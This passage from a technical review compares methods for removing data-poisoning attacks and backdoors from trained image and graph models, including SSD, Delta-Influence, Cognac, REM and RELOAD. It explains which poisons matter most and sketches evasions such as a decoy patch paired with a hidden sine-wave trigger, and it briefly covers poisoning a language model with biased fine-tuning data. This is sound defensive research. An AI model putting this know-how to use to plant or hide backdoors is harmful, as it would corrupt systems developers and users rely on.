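| SSD, settings chosen as in the benchmark | 83.4% | −5.68 |
| SSD with the new search | 87.5% | −3.76 |
| Loss-free importance with the new search | 92.5% | −2.62 |
| XLF with the new search | 93.7% | −1.41 |

XLF with the new search closed about 92% of the gap between the poisoned model and the clean one, compared with about 80% for SSD and 27% for retraining. XLF's results were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2 points against 14 for SSD. Most of the gain in healing came from the search and the older loss-free measure. XLF itself added only 1.2 points, but it nearly halved the loss in accuracy.

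A score of 93.7% doesn't give the poison success rate, because the remaining errors could be cats now misclassified as dogs or cats still classified as airplanes, and only the second kind helps the attacker. Some of the shortfall probably comes from stopping at 20%, since a perfect repair would leave about 10%. When the search took larger steps and so tended to overshoot, healing rose to 95.6% and the accuracy loss rose to 1.8 points.

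With every poison flagged, XLF healed 94.5%, hardly more than its average over all levels of α. This supports the argument that the size of the flagged set matters little to the method. Retraining does better when every poison is flagged, so a developer who has found them all and can afford to retrain should do so.

### Repairing a model from one poison

Schoepf and Foster also tested the method with a single flagged image. XLF healed 68.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, and lost 1.3 points of ordinary accuracy. SSD had no effect, even with the new search.

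With only one flagged image, the share of flagged images with the attacker's label can only be 100% or zero. The search therefore stops as soon as that image changes class, even if the model still misclassifies many other stamped images. The effect of step size fits this explanation, since healing was 50% when the search took very small steps and 81% when it took very large ones. If the single image happened to be a real airplane, a successful repair would leave its label unchanged, and the search would keep shrinking weights until it damaged the model.

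### Sine waves and moving patches

The vision transformer tests, where retraining had left much of the damage in place, used the same settings as the CIFAR experiments. The table shows the share of poison healed, averaged over α from 0.1 to 1. The SSD results use the new search.

| Data and trigger | Retraining | SSD | XLF | Accuracy lost with XLF (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 26% | 86% | 97% | 0.5 |
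| Imagenette, sine wave | 26% | 29% | 81% | 2.1 |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 65% | 75% | 98% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 40% | 68% | 71% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 65% | 76% | 68% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, moving patch | 71% | 70% | 97% | 0.5 |

XLF worked well against the patch that appeared in a random corner, but less well against the sine wave, which covers the whole image. Schoepf and Foster suggest that a trigger is easier to remove when it is clearly separate from the picture. Against the sine wave on ImageNet, XLF did little better than retraining. SSD removed more of the poison's effect, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.2 points.

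The 71% for the fixed patch on ImageNet needs a different explanation. Schoepf and Foster point out that a model has more difficulty returning to the right answer when there are 1,000 classes. The 20% limit may also be too high, because only about one in 1,000 randomly stamped images would belong to the attacker's class. But neither factor explains why XLF healed 97% with the moving patch, which had the same classes and limit. The model trained on the moving patch had learned the trigger less completely, which may have made the repair easier.

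Single-image repairs were less reliable on these models. On Imagenette, XLF healed 72% for the fixed patch but only 24% for the sine wave, compared with 14% without repair. No method had any effect against the moving patch. A single image shows that patch in only one of the four corners, so the repair would have to generalise to the other three.

### When no small group of weights is responsible

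If Goel and colleagues' explanation is right, shrinking weights should fail against corruption with no common pattern. Schoepf and colleagues tested this in 2025 for *REM*. They applied *Potion*, a method whose development Schoepf also led, to random label errors, swaps between two classes and the white-patch backdoor. It did very well on the backdoor but failed badly on the less regular corruptions, even when the developer had found all the bad examples. They conclude that the method depends on the unwanted information sitting in a small part of the network.

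Schoepf and Foster had left label errors out of their tests because the flagged examples and the unfound ones have no common pattern for a method to unlearn. They expected unlearning to work once the developer had found every wrong label, because the model could then treat each image like one it had never seen. The later results suggest that this method fails even with full detection. The model may memorise each image's label in different weights, so shrinking them all would affect too much of the network.

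Label errors are a mild test because nobody designed them to resist repair. The Witches' Brew attack, whose poisons share no visible pattern, comes closer to that. SSD failed against it in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, even with every poison flagged. The experiments don't show where in the network the attack takes effect. The poisons push the model towards one wrong answer on one image, and they may do so through the same weights the model uses for ordinary images of the two classes involved.

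Researchers also disagree on how to recognise the responsible weights. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, which resets selected weights to random values and then fine-tunes the model. For each weight, RELOAD divides the size of the flagged set's total gradient by the size of the training data's total gradient, and it resets the weights with the lowest ratios. The reasoning is that training has already adjusted these weights to suit the flagged examples, so little gradient remains. SSD instead selects weights with a high ratio. Both methods could work because they measure different things. Opposite gradients cancel in RELOAD's totals but not in SSD's averages of squared gradients. But a high ratio in SSD then does not prove that a weight stores the backdoor.

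Neither Goel and colleagues nor Schoepf and Foster tested an attacker who knew about dampening and tried to resist it. Such an attacker could design a trigger that activates weights the model needs for ordinary photographs. Shrinking those weights enough to remove the backdoor would then make the model less accurate. The sine-wave trigger may work partly this way, although its designers didn't have dampening in mind. The smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues built from slow waves would be a natural next test, because most of the energy in photographs is in the same waves.

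## Deleting the poisons that matter most

In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, the flagged set was a random sample of the poisons, and only its size varied. A developer who starts from a visible failure, such as a photograph of a cat that the model called an airplane, gets a different kind of flagged set. Li and colleagues designed Delta-Influence to trace one such error back to the training images that caused it. In one experiment, deleting those images and retraining the model removed the attack, although they had found only a fifth of the poisons.

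### Tracing one error to its causes

An influence function gives every training image a score for how strongly it supports the model's answer on one particular input. The simplest detector deletes the images with the highest scores, but it often misses poisons. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) explains that networks tend to learn poisons early and with high confidence, so by the end of training the poisons' errors and gradients are close to zero. Because the score depends on the gradient's length, the poisons rank too low. Dividing each gradient by its length improved one measure of the ranking by up to 25 times in a test that mixed handwritten digits with photographs.

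Delta-Influence instead looks at how the scores change when the developer alters the input:

1. Calculate the influence of every training image on the misclassified input.
2. Alter the input and its label, and calculate the influences again. Repeat this with several different alterations.
3. For each training image, count the alterations that lowered its influence by more than a set threshold.
4. Flag the image if nearly all of them did.

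In the airplane example, the stamped training images strongly support the answer "airplane" for a cat with a white patch. They should not support the answer "frog" for a distorted copy of the same cat, so their influence falls with each such alteration. A clean image's influence usually changes little or in no consistent direction. Some clean images also lose influence after one or two alterations, and step 4 is meant to screen those out.

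Li and colleagues found that they had to change both the label and the image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues designed. When they changed only the label, they found every poison, but only 6.3% of the flagged images were poisons. When they changed only the image, they found 8% of the poisons. Changing both let them find every poison, and 13.3% of the flagged images were poisons.

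### Six attacks on CIFAR images

The team trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked each with a BadNets patch, the smooth trigger (which they call a frequency trigger) and Witches' Brew. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100 they poisoned 125, or 350 for the patch, which needed more to be effective. They averaged results over three runs and counted an attack as removed if the poison success rate after retraining was below 5%.

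The first version of *Δ-Influence* (2024) reports that the method removed the attack in all six settings. The next best detectors each did so in three. One, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups by the network's internal responses and discards the smaller group. The other applies a simple cutoff to scores from EK-FAC, a method of approximating influence functions in deep networks. Δ-Influence also uses EK-FAC to calculate its scores, so its advantage over that detector comes from the alterations.

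The last two columns of this table follow from the published recall and precision, and are approximate.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Images deleted | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,820 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 3,760 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,940 | 403 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 96.9% | 37.3% | 910 | 11 |
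| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 4,310 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,710 | 47 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a developer can remove the patch without finding every poison but must find nearly all of them to remove the frequency trigger. They recommend testing corrective unlearning on the frequency trigger because the patch is too easy to remove. Delta-Influence found every frequency poison, so its results don't show how many could have stayed in the data without restoring the backdoor.

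Frequency poisons are also harder for some detectors to find. On CIFAR-10, a detector that looks for unusual high-frequency patterns found 72.3% of the patch poisons but only 3.2% of the frequency poisons, whose trigger avoids those patterns.

### 97 poisons out of 500

On CIFAR-10, the Witches' Brew attack stopped working even though the retained set still held 403 poisons, over 80% of the original number. Li and colleagues suspected that the 97 detected poisons had caused nearly all of the damage. To check, they trained another model with the 97 detected poisons but without the 403 undetected ones. They did the same on CIFAR-100.

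| Poisons deleted | Poisons left | Poison success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the 97 detected | 403 | 0% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10, the 403 undetected | 97 | 100% | 92.23% |
| CIFAR-100, the 78 detected | 47 | 0% | 71.92% |
| CIFAR-100, the 47 undetected | 78 | 100% | 72.79% |

On CIFAR-100, deleting the detected group may have worked better only because that group contained more poisons. On CIFAR-10, the detected group was a quarter the size of the other, so the number of poisons can't explain the difference there.

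The deletion of clean images might explain part of it, though. At a precision of 3.3%, deleting the detected set also removed about 2,840 clean images, while the comparison run removed none. The detector flagged those images for their influence on the target, so many of them may belong to the attacker's class, which has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Losing half of that class might have made the new model less likely to give the attacker's answer, even with all the poisons still present. Deleting only the clean images from the detected set would show whether this happened.

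The percentages also rest on only three runs, each with a single target image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the attack's success depends on the target and on chance. They tried to get 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10's test set misclassified as each of the other nine classes, and trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations. The attack worked 79% of the time. It worked in all eight models for 59% of the combinations, but for 17% of the combinations it worked in fewer than 40% of the models.

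Retraining therefore sometimes defeats Witches' Brew even if the developer deletes nothing. Three failures in a row would happen by luck about once in a hundred times for an attack that works 79% of the time, and about once in five for one that works 40% of the time. The matching result on CIFAR-100 makes luck less likely, but the clean images could have affected the results on both datasets in the same way.

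Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) give better evidence, in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, that a few poisons cause most of an attack's effect. They tried different combinations of 500 Witches' Brew poisons for CIFAR-10 to find the smallest group that could sustain the attack. That group contained only 8% of the poisons, about 40 images, and the attack failed when only the other 460 were left.

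Their explanation is that few images can be turned into good poisons. A gradient has one number for every weight in the network, so it is hard to match the mislabelled target's gradient with faint changes to an image. The attacker succeeds only with images where a small change in pixels changes the gradient sharply. The match stays poor for most images, so those images add little to the attack.

The 97 poisons that Delta-Influence found could easily include most of the 40 or so that matter. A random sample of 97 poisons would contain only about eight of them. The developer in the earlier sections who inspects a random fifth of the data would therefore probably fail to stop this attack, even though α is about 0.2 in both cases.

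A comparison using Scrub supports the same conclusion. The detector that looks for fast waves found 93.6% of the Witches' Brew poisons on CIFAR-10, with a precision of 10.2%, and both figures are far better than Delta-Influence's. But when Li and colleagues tested Scrub with each detector's flagged set, it removed the attack only with the set from Delta-Influence. The roughly 32 poisons that the fast-wave detector missed may have included some of the few that mattered.

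A similar result should not be expected for a backdoor, whether its trigger is a patch or a smooth pattern, because the poisoned images are interchangeable. With Witches' Brew, each poison has its own pixel changes, and some worked better than others.

The proportion of poisons that matter also depends on how the developer trains the model. Yang and colleagues found that about 90% of the poisons were effective in transfer learning, where the developer keeps an existing network fixed and trains only a new last layer. In that setting, the attacker has to match only the network's internal description of the target. This description has far fewer numbers than the gradient of a whole network, so most images can be made to fit it. The developer would therefore have to find nearly all the poisons, as with the frequency trigger.

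Effective poisons are hard to identify by their error. Yang and colleagues tried dropping the images with the highest error or the lowest confidence during training, but this removed many clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. They had more success with gradients. A few epochs into training, the gradients of effective poisons become unlike those of other images in their class and unlike each other. Their method, EPIC, repeatedly groups the images in each class by gradient and drops any image left in a group by itself. A developer could use it when retraining without a flagged set, since it needs neither a known poison nor a known target.

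### The cost of deleting clean images

A detector with low precision flags many more images than there are poisons. To remove the 500 frequency poisons from CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence deletes about 3,760 images, 3,260 of them clean. EK-FAC with a simple cutoff also finds all 500, but its precision is 2.9%, so it deletes about 17,200 images, more than a third of the training set.

Removing a few thousand images before retraining can reduce accuracy only slightly. In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR-10, the model trained without the detected set was 1.2 points less accurate than the one trained with all the clean images but without the undetected poisons. The difference on CIFAR-100 was 0.9 points.

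The losses were larger on Imagenette, a smaller dataset with larger images. The team raised the share of poisoned images to 10% and used a bigger patch. Starting from one misclassified input, both detectors found at least 99% of the patch poisons, and retraining brought the poison success rate below 1%. EK-FAC had a precision of 22.1%, which implies deleting about 45% of the training set, and the retrained model's ordinary accuracy was 68.7%. Delta-Influence had a precision of 49%, deleted about 20% of the training set and reached 79.7% accuracy. EK-FAC also removed all three attacks on this dataset, so Delta-Influence's only advantage was that it kept more of the clean data.

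Using more known errors can improve precision. When the team started from ten misclassified inputs instead of one and flagged only the training images linked to enough of them, Delta-Influence's precision for the patch rose from 49% to 67.2%, while accuracy hardly changed, at 79.9%. The same step helped EK-FAC more, raising its precision from 22.1% to 48.9% and its accuracy from 68.7% to 77.8%. For the frequency trigger, using ten inputs raised Delta-Influence's precision by only three points and did not improve accuracy.

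The frequency test on Imagenette probably used fewer poisons than the 10% given in the general description of the experiment. EK-FAC found nearly every poison in that test, with a precision of 10.5%. If 10% of the images had been poisoned, it would have flagged about 95% of the training set, and a network trained on the remaining 5% would be unlikely to reach the reported accuracy of 72.4%.

### Which removal methods tolerate a mixed flagged set

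Goel and colleagues did not test flagged sets that include clean images. Li and colleagues applied the same five remedies to the sets that Delta-Influence flagged.

| Remedy | Attack removed | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Yes | Little loss |
| Fine-tuning (CF) | Yes | Little loss |
| Scrub | Yes | Loss from false positives |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Yes | Loss from false positives |
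| Bad Teacher | No | Not the main problem |

Retraining and fine-tuning only leave out the flagged images, so they lose little when clean images are flagged by mistake. Scrub instead trains the model to forget them. With the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, 87% of the flagged images are clean, so most of this forgetting moves the model away from correct answers.

The team also ran Scrub on the sets flagged by EK-FAC, activation clustering and a third detector, spectral signatures. Each resulting model was no better than an untrained network, and had lost its backdoor only because it had lost everything else it had learned. Li and colleagues describe Scrub's loss of accuracy with Delta-Influence as significant in one comparison and minor in another, so its size is uncertain, but it was clearly much smaller than with the less precise detectors.

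SSD has trouble because it averages importance over the flagged set, and clean images dilute the average. In the earlier example with three weights, the white-patch weight was 80 times as important to a pure flagged set as to the training data, well above the threshold κ of 10. At a precision of 13.3%, the ratio falls to about 11. At 2.9%, it falls to about 2.5, and SSD no longer shrinks the weight. The developer can lower κ so that it does, but SSD then also shrinks weights that matter for ordinary images. A method that worked with a tenth of the poisons and no clean images may therefore do badly with all 500 poisons in a flagged set of 17,200.

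The success of fine-tuning is harder to explain. On Imagenette, it kept more accuracy than retraining, with a slightly higher poison success rate. But Pawelczyk and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little or nothing against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, even though they deleted every poison. Li and colleagues used the training settings from Goel's benchmark, which may change the weights more than Pawelczyk's version did. The experiments also differ in the number of targets, about 30 for Pawelczyk and at most three per dataset for Li. Deleting thousands of influential clean images may also have helped fine-tuning in a way that deleting only the poisons does not. Until someone runs both versions of fine-tuning on the same targets, a developer who fine-tunes after a clean-label attack should check the affected input before trusting the repair.

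### Where the method can fail

Delta-Influence needs at least one input that the attack makes the model misclassify. A developer who has found stamped images in the training data has known poisons but may not have such an input. If the attack uses a visible patch, the developer could make one by pasting the patch onto a test photograph. This would not work for Witches' Brew, because a known poison does not reveal which image the attacker is targeting.

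*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target* describes a way to look for the target. The method calculates the influence of the training data on every input in a collection and ranks the inputs by how many training examples have unusually high influence on them. Most inputs have only a few such examples, but an attacked input has a whole group of them, the poisons. The developer then removes the examples with the most influence on the top-ranked input. This works only if the collection contains the target, so it would miss a suitcase that has not yet reached the scanner.

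Setting the detection thresholds is also difficult. The team tuned each detector on a small validation set to balance the share of poisons found against the number of false positives. This requires some images already known to be poisoned or clean, and a developer facing a new attack may have none. The developer can at least retrain and check whether the affected input is now classified correctly, but each attempt requires a full training run, and one corrected input is little evidence that the rest of the backdoor is gone.

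All of these experiments used small image datasets with classes of roughly equal size. Earlier detectors that start from one misclassified input, including the one that divides gradients by their length, did worse on unbalanced data, according to *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024). Nobody appears to have checked whether Delta-Influence also does worse on such data.

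Influence scores have been less accurate on language models. *f-INE* (2025) added biased instructions about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset, which made the model's answers about him more negative, and then ranked all the examples by influence. The best method placed just over 60% of the biased instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, and an older method, LESS, placed 44% there. Deleting the best method's top fifth would still leave nearly 40% of the poisons in the data. The remaining poisons could be the less important ones, as with Witches' Brew, but a high score may not identify the examples that matter. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing the data.

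## Methods designed to work from a small flagged sample

Selective Synaptic Dampening and Potion don't train on the retained set, so undetected poisons can't restore a backdoor. But both reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, and neither works well on wrong labels. Three newer methods do train on the retained set and are designed to stop the model from relearning the attack. Cognac repairs models of networks, such as networks of citations between papers. Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) and RELOAD are more general, and their tests with few flagged poisons used mostly images.

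### Poisons that affect their neighbours

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, which in a citation graph are papers joined by citations. A node's features record which words the paper contains, and its label is the paper's topic. A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers. Each layer combines a node's list with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. After two layers, a paper's list also reflects papers two citations away. This usually helps the network predict a paper's topic because papers on the same topic tend to cite each other, a property called homophily.

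Message passing also spreads the effects of an attack. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies two attacks that make a model confuse two classes. In one, the attacker swaps labels between the classes. In the other, the attacker adds false edges between them, so nodes in each class receive numbers from the other. In a simplified model of the label attack, swapping a tenth of the labels brings the average lists of numbers for the two classes a fifth closer together.

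Deleting the flagged nodes therefore leaves two problems. The layers have learned to produce wrong labels, and the lists for neighbouring nodes have shifted. Cognac has a separate procedure for each.

### How Cognac works

In a network with n layers, a node can only affect nodes up to n steps away, and many of those hardly change. Cognac looks for the most affected ones:

1. Run the trained model on the graph and record its output for every node.
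2. Invert the features of the flagged nodes, so that each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes 0, and run the model again.
3. Rank the other nodes by how much their outputs changed, and select the top few percent.

The method then adjusts the model to move these nodes away from the flagged ones. Let z_v be the list for an affected node, z_p the list for one of its unflagged neighbours, and z_n the list for a flagged node. The loss is:

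L = −log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_n)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when z_v becomes more similar to z_p and less similar to z_n. Some unflagged neighbours may be undetected poisons, but homophily should make most neighbours a good guide to the node's true class.

The second procedure alternates gradient ascent on the flagged nodes, which increases the model's error on their recorded labels, with gradient descent on the retained nodes. The retained nodes include the undetected poisons, so descent strengthens the attack while ascent weakens it. Kolipaka and colleagues give ascent and descent separate optimisers (the routines that turn gradients into weight changes) and separate starting learning rates, so the developer can adjust the balance between them. A lower rate for ascent usually worked better.

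For false edges, Cognac treats the nodes at both ends of each flagged edge as flagged. The developer therefore must know whether the attacker changed nodes or edges, but not how they were changed.

### Results with 5% of the poisons flagged

Kolipaka and colleagues tested Cognac on ten graphs of citations, co-authors and products bought together, with between 2,120 and 169,343 nodes. The label attack changed the labels of between 1.5% and 39% of the training nodes. They report that with only 5% of the mislabelled nodes flagged (α = 0.05), Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy on the two attacked classes and did better than retraining. On the Cora citation graph, 5% is about 11 of roughly 220 mislabelled nodes.

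Existing methods, including Scrub and GIF (an influence-function update adapted to graphs), mostly failed on these attacks even when every poison was flagged. Fine-tuning on the retained set did better and sometimes matched retraining.

The next table shows what each part of Cognac contributes. Accuracy is in percent, and CS is a graph of computer scientists linked by co-authorship.

| | CS, attacked classes | CS, other classes | Cora, attacked classes | Cora, other classes |
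|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 44.3 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Moving neighbours only | 47.2 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| Ascent and descent only | 67.2 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Cognac | 79.3 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Training on clean data | 90.1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 60.7 |

Moving the neighbours helped little by itself and made the model worse on Cora, probably because this step doesn't use labels. It helped a lot when combined with ascent and descent. The choice of neighbours also matters. Selecting them with a step from MEGU, an earlier graph method, took eight times as long and resulted in only 48.7% accuracy on Cora's attacked classes.

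On Cora, Cognac did better on the attacked classes than a model trained on clean data, but lost four points on the other classes. A model that assigns more nodes to the attacked classes would show both effects, so the 75.5% may overstate the repair. The loss of 7.5 points on the other CS classes is unusually large, since Cognac lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points there when averaged over different values of α.

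Kolipaka and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack, in which the attacker sets certain features to 1 in some training nodes and gives those nodes a fixed label. On Cora, accuracy on the attacked inputs rose from 25.6% to 78.2% with Cognac, 64.1% with Scrub and 46.9% with retraining. On two other graphs, retraining reached about 92% and Cognac did about as well. They do not give α for this test, but retraining's high accuracy on those two graphs suggests that most of the poisons there were flagged.

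Flagging more nodes sometimes made the repair worse. Deleting a mislabelled paper also deletes its citations, which are genuine and help the model classify neighbouring papers. With every mislabelled node on Cora flagged, Cognac reached 69.3% on the attacked classes when it deleted the nodes and 77.2% when it kept them but removed their labels. With a quarter flagged, deletion was slightly better, at 67.8% against 64.8%.

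### What Cognac's tests assume

For every combination of attack, graph, method and α, the team tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best average accuracy on the attacked and other classes in a validation set. Few developers could copy this search. They could probably identify the attacked classes from the flagged nodes, but they would also need validation nodes with correct labels. All the methods were tuned this way, so the ranking is fair, but the accuracies are probably higher than a developer would get.

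The search also takes a lot of computation. Cognac is about eight times faster than retraining, but each trial could take up to a quarter of the original training time, so 100 trials could take as long as 25 full training runs. The team found that Cognac scored well with most settings, so a developer may need far fewer trials.

The team used strong attacks because it wanted a large gap between the poisoned and clean models. An earlier experiment shows why this matters. In *Corrective Unlearning For Graph Neural Networks*, Kolipaka (2025) added 50 nodes with a trigger to Cora and flagged all of them. Scrub reduced the poison success rate from 98.5% to zero, and MEGU reduced it to 9.2%. Both methods looked adequate on this attack but failed on the label swaps and false edges.

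None of the attackers knew about Cognac. Kolipaka and colleagues say that the flagged set must be representative of all the poisons. The step that moves neighbours only reaches nodes a few edges away from a flagged one, so an attacker could put most of the undetected poisons out of reach by spreading the poisons over distant parts of the graph. The method also relies on homophily, and the team tested it mainly on homophilic graphs.

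### Two axes for comparing repairs

A developer who doesn't know the type of corruption needs a method that handles both backdoors and wrong labels. Schoepf and colleagues designed REM for this purpose after comparing existing methods along two axes, α (which they call the discovery rate) and the regularity of the corruption.

One proposed measure of regularity is a consistency score. To score a corrupted image, researchers train models on different numbers of the other corrupted images and record how often the models predict its corrupted label. A cat with the white patch would score high, and a cat randomly mislabelled as a ship would score low.

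| Method | Where it works | Why it fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, fine-tuning, Scrub | High α | Unfound poisons teach the model the attack again |
| Potion | Regular corruption, even at low α | No small group of weights holds irregular errors |
| Gradient ascent | Mainly regular corruption | Removing scattered errors damages the model |
| Example-tied dropout | Irregular corruption, at any α | The shared part of the network learns the backdoor |

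Example-tied dropout, the last method in the table, works during training and needs no flagged set. Each layer has a shared part, which processes every image, and a reserve, in which each image uses its own fixed, random selection of neurons. The network tends to store what is peculiar to one image, such as a random wrong label, in that image's reserve neurons, so switching off the whole reserve after training removes much of this information. But hundreds of stamped images share the link from the white patch to "airplane", so the shared part learns it.

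### Redirecting the poisons

REM adds a similar reserve to a model that is already trained. In the airplane example with 100 of the 500 poisons flagged, it works as follows:

1. Add extra channels with random weights to each layer of the network.
2. Using only the original network, train it away from the label "airplane" on the 100 flagged images until fewer than 20 still get that label.
3. Train the enlarged network on all 50,000 images with their recorded labels, including the poisons. Every image passes through the whole original network and a fifth of the added part. All the flagged images use the same fifth, and every other image uses its own random fifth. At the same time, keep training the original network away from the attacker's label on the flagged images.
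4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to ten epochs, then discard the added part.

In step 3, the enlarged network learns to classify the flagged images as airplanes, while the original network learns not to. Both can succeed if the added channels carry the link from the patch to "airplane". The unfound poisons should then affect the original network less, because the added channels already account for some of their labels. But each unfound poison uses a random fifth of the added channels, which overlaps only partly with the fifth that the flagged images use. The method did better in a test where the team gave all the corrupted images the same fifth, which a developer could not do without knowing which images were corrupted.

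Step 2 uses Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent originally designed for language models. Plain gradient ascent can increase the error without limit and ruin the model. NPO prevents this by comparing the model with an earlier reference copy.

Schoepf and colleagues checked the redirection on the backdoor, with half the poisons flagged. The original network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the corrupted images before the repair and to about 10% afterwards, while the enlarged network still gave that label to most of them. They describe 10% as random chance, but a perfect repair would also produce that rate.

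### How well REM works

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-9 and 1,000 corrupted images. The table shows averages over ten values of α from 0.1 to 1 and three kinds of corruption: random label errors, swaps between two classes and the white-patch backdoor.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Scrub | 47.1% | 90.7% |
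| Fine-tuning | 49.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

These networks had only half the usual capacity, which left room for the added part. Smaller networks memorise fewer wrong labels, which made the task easier for every method. On a full-sized network, REM corrected 65.4% of the corrupted images and was still the best method, about 11 points ahead of NPO. A developer who has already trained a full-sized model should expect a result closer to 65.4%.

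Example-tied dropout corrected 57.0%, more than retraining did, without using any flagged images. But the developer would have to use it from the start of training, before knowing about any poisons. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points.

REM also did best on a vision transformer trained to read house numbers. It corrected 84.7% of the corrupted images, compared with 80.3% for gradient ascent and 65.3% for retraining. On Imagenette with 100 corrupted images, REM corrected 76.0%, compared with 67.6% for Scrub.

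Potion's poor result is harder to interpret. In a second CIFAR-10 comparison, the team reduced the share of the added part that each image used from 20% to 5%. Although Potion has no added part, it then corrected 78.5%, with an ordinary accuracy of 85.8%. REM corrected 85.4%, a much smaller lead over Potion than in the first comparison. The team may have trained the networks in the second comparison with example-tied dropout, which would help Potion with random label errors.

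REM took 10.7% as long as the original training, slightly less time than Scrub. It used the same settings for every network, dataset and type of corruption. The rule for stopping step 2 needs only the flagged images and their recorded labels, so a developer could apply it without knowing the true labels. But the 20% limit has to be above random chance, so a task with two classes would need a higher limit.

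### How much the redirection contributes

Schoepf and colleagues' own results suggest that redirection matters less than they claim when they call it essential. Full REM corrected 81.2% of the corrupted images, and NPO alone corrected 64.8%. When they replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set and kept training the original network away from the flagged labels, the method still corrected 77.3%. Most of the gain over NPO therefore came from combining training on the retained set with continued training away from the flagged labels.

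This simpler version resembles Cognac's ascent and descent, which also produced much of that method's improvement. Scrub alternates between forgetting and preservation too, but it did far worse in both studies. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that it failed on graphs because its preservation rounds train the model to imitate the poisoned one.

REM can correct errors that nobody has flagged. With half of the random label errors flagged, it corrected about 77% of all mislabelled images in two of three runs and 75% in the third. Even if it corrected every flagged image, it must have classified at least half of the unflagged ones correctly. The network may have classified some of these correctly before the repair, because it hadn't memorised every wrong label.

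All of these tests used fairly simple corruption. The team did not try Witches' Brew or an attacker who knows about REM, and they assumed that every flagged image was corrupted. A flagged clean image would use the same added channels as the poisons, and the method would train the original network away from the image's correct label.

### Resetting weights without the flagged images

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* presents RELOAD mainly as a privacy method. Its purpose is to let a company delete someone's data immediately and repair the model later. At the end of training, the company saves the total gradient of the training data. Once the flagged examples are gone, it calculates the gradient of the retained set and subtracts:

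g_flagged = g_all − g_retained

RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step with this result, then resets weights and fine-tunes the model on the retained set until convergence. Someone removing poisons can keep the flagged images and calculate their gradient directly, so the saved gradient has little value here. It matters more whether the reset makes fine-tuning work when some poisons remain in the data.

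In a test on CIFAR-10 with 100 backdoor poisons, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy whenever the flagged fraction, α, was at least 0.1, while other methods often performed poorly at low α. At α = 0.1, 90 of the poisoned images remained in the retained set. The paper reports that, for every type of corruption it tested, RELOAD succeeded with fewer than 80% of the bad examples flagged. Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD against backdoors on CIFAR-100 but took much more computation.

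This success is surprising because the last step, fine-tuning, trains the model on the undetected poisons. A separate experiment, in which RELOAD made a network forget the digit 8, suggests that the result depends heavily on this step. After the ascent step, 8 was still the network's most likely output for an image of an 8. After the reset, the network gave nearly every image the same label, and fine-tuning had to restore its ability to tell the digits apart.

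Retraining on about as many leftover poisons restored the backdoor in Goel and colleagues' benchmark. RELOAD may avoid this because it keeps most of the trained weights and so needs less training on the poisons. If so, longer fine-tuning could restore the backdoor, and a developer should measure the poison success rate as training continues. Bad Teacher's good result is also unexpected, since the method performed poorly in the earlier benchmark. The two sets of experiments may differ in ways that affect RELOAD's results too.

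A developer also has to choose the size of the ascent step and the share of weights to reset, usually without knowing the true labels of the flagged images. The corrective tests reuse attacks from earlier work, so the attacks were not designed to counter RELOAD.

### An attacker with two triggers

Cognac, REM and RELOAD all use the flagged examples to learn what to remove, so an attacker could try to make those examples misleading. Suppose the attacker stamps a white patch on 250 images and labels them "airplane", then adds a faint sine wave to another 250 and labels them "ship". People can easily see the patch but not the wave, so the developer might find 200 of the patched images and none of the others.

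Here α is 0.4, and these methods have worked at much lower values. But REM's shared channels would learn only the patch, and RELOAD would use the gradients of patched images to select which weights to reset. Both would then train on all 250 images with the sine wave, which would probably keep the second backdoor in place. The developer might not notice, because tests with the white patch would show a successful repair.

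## Removing poisons from large pretrained models

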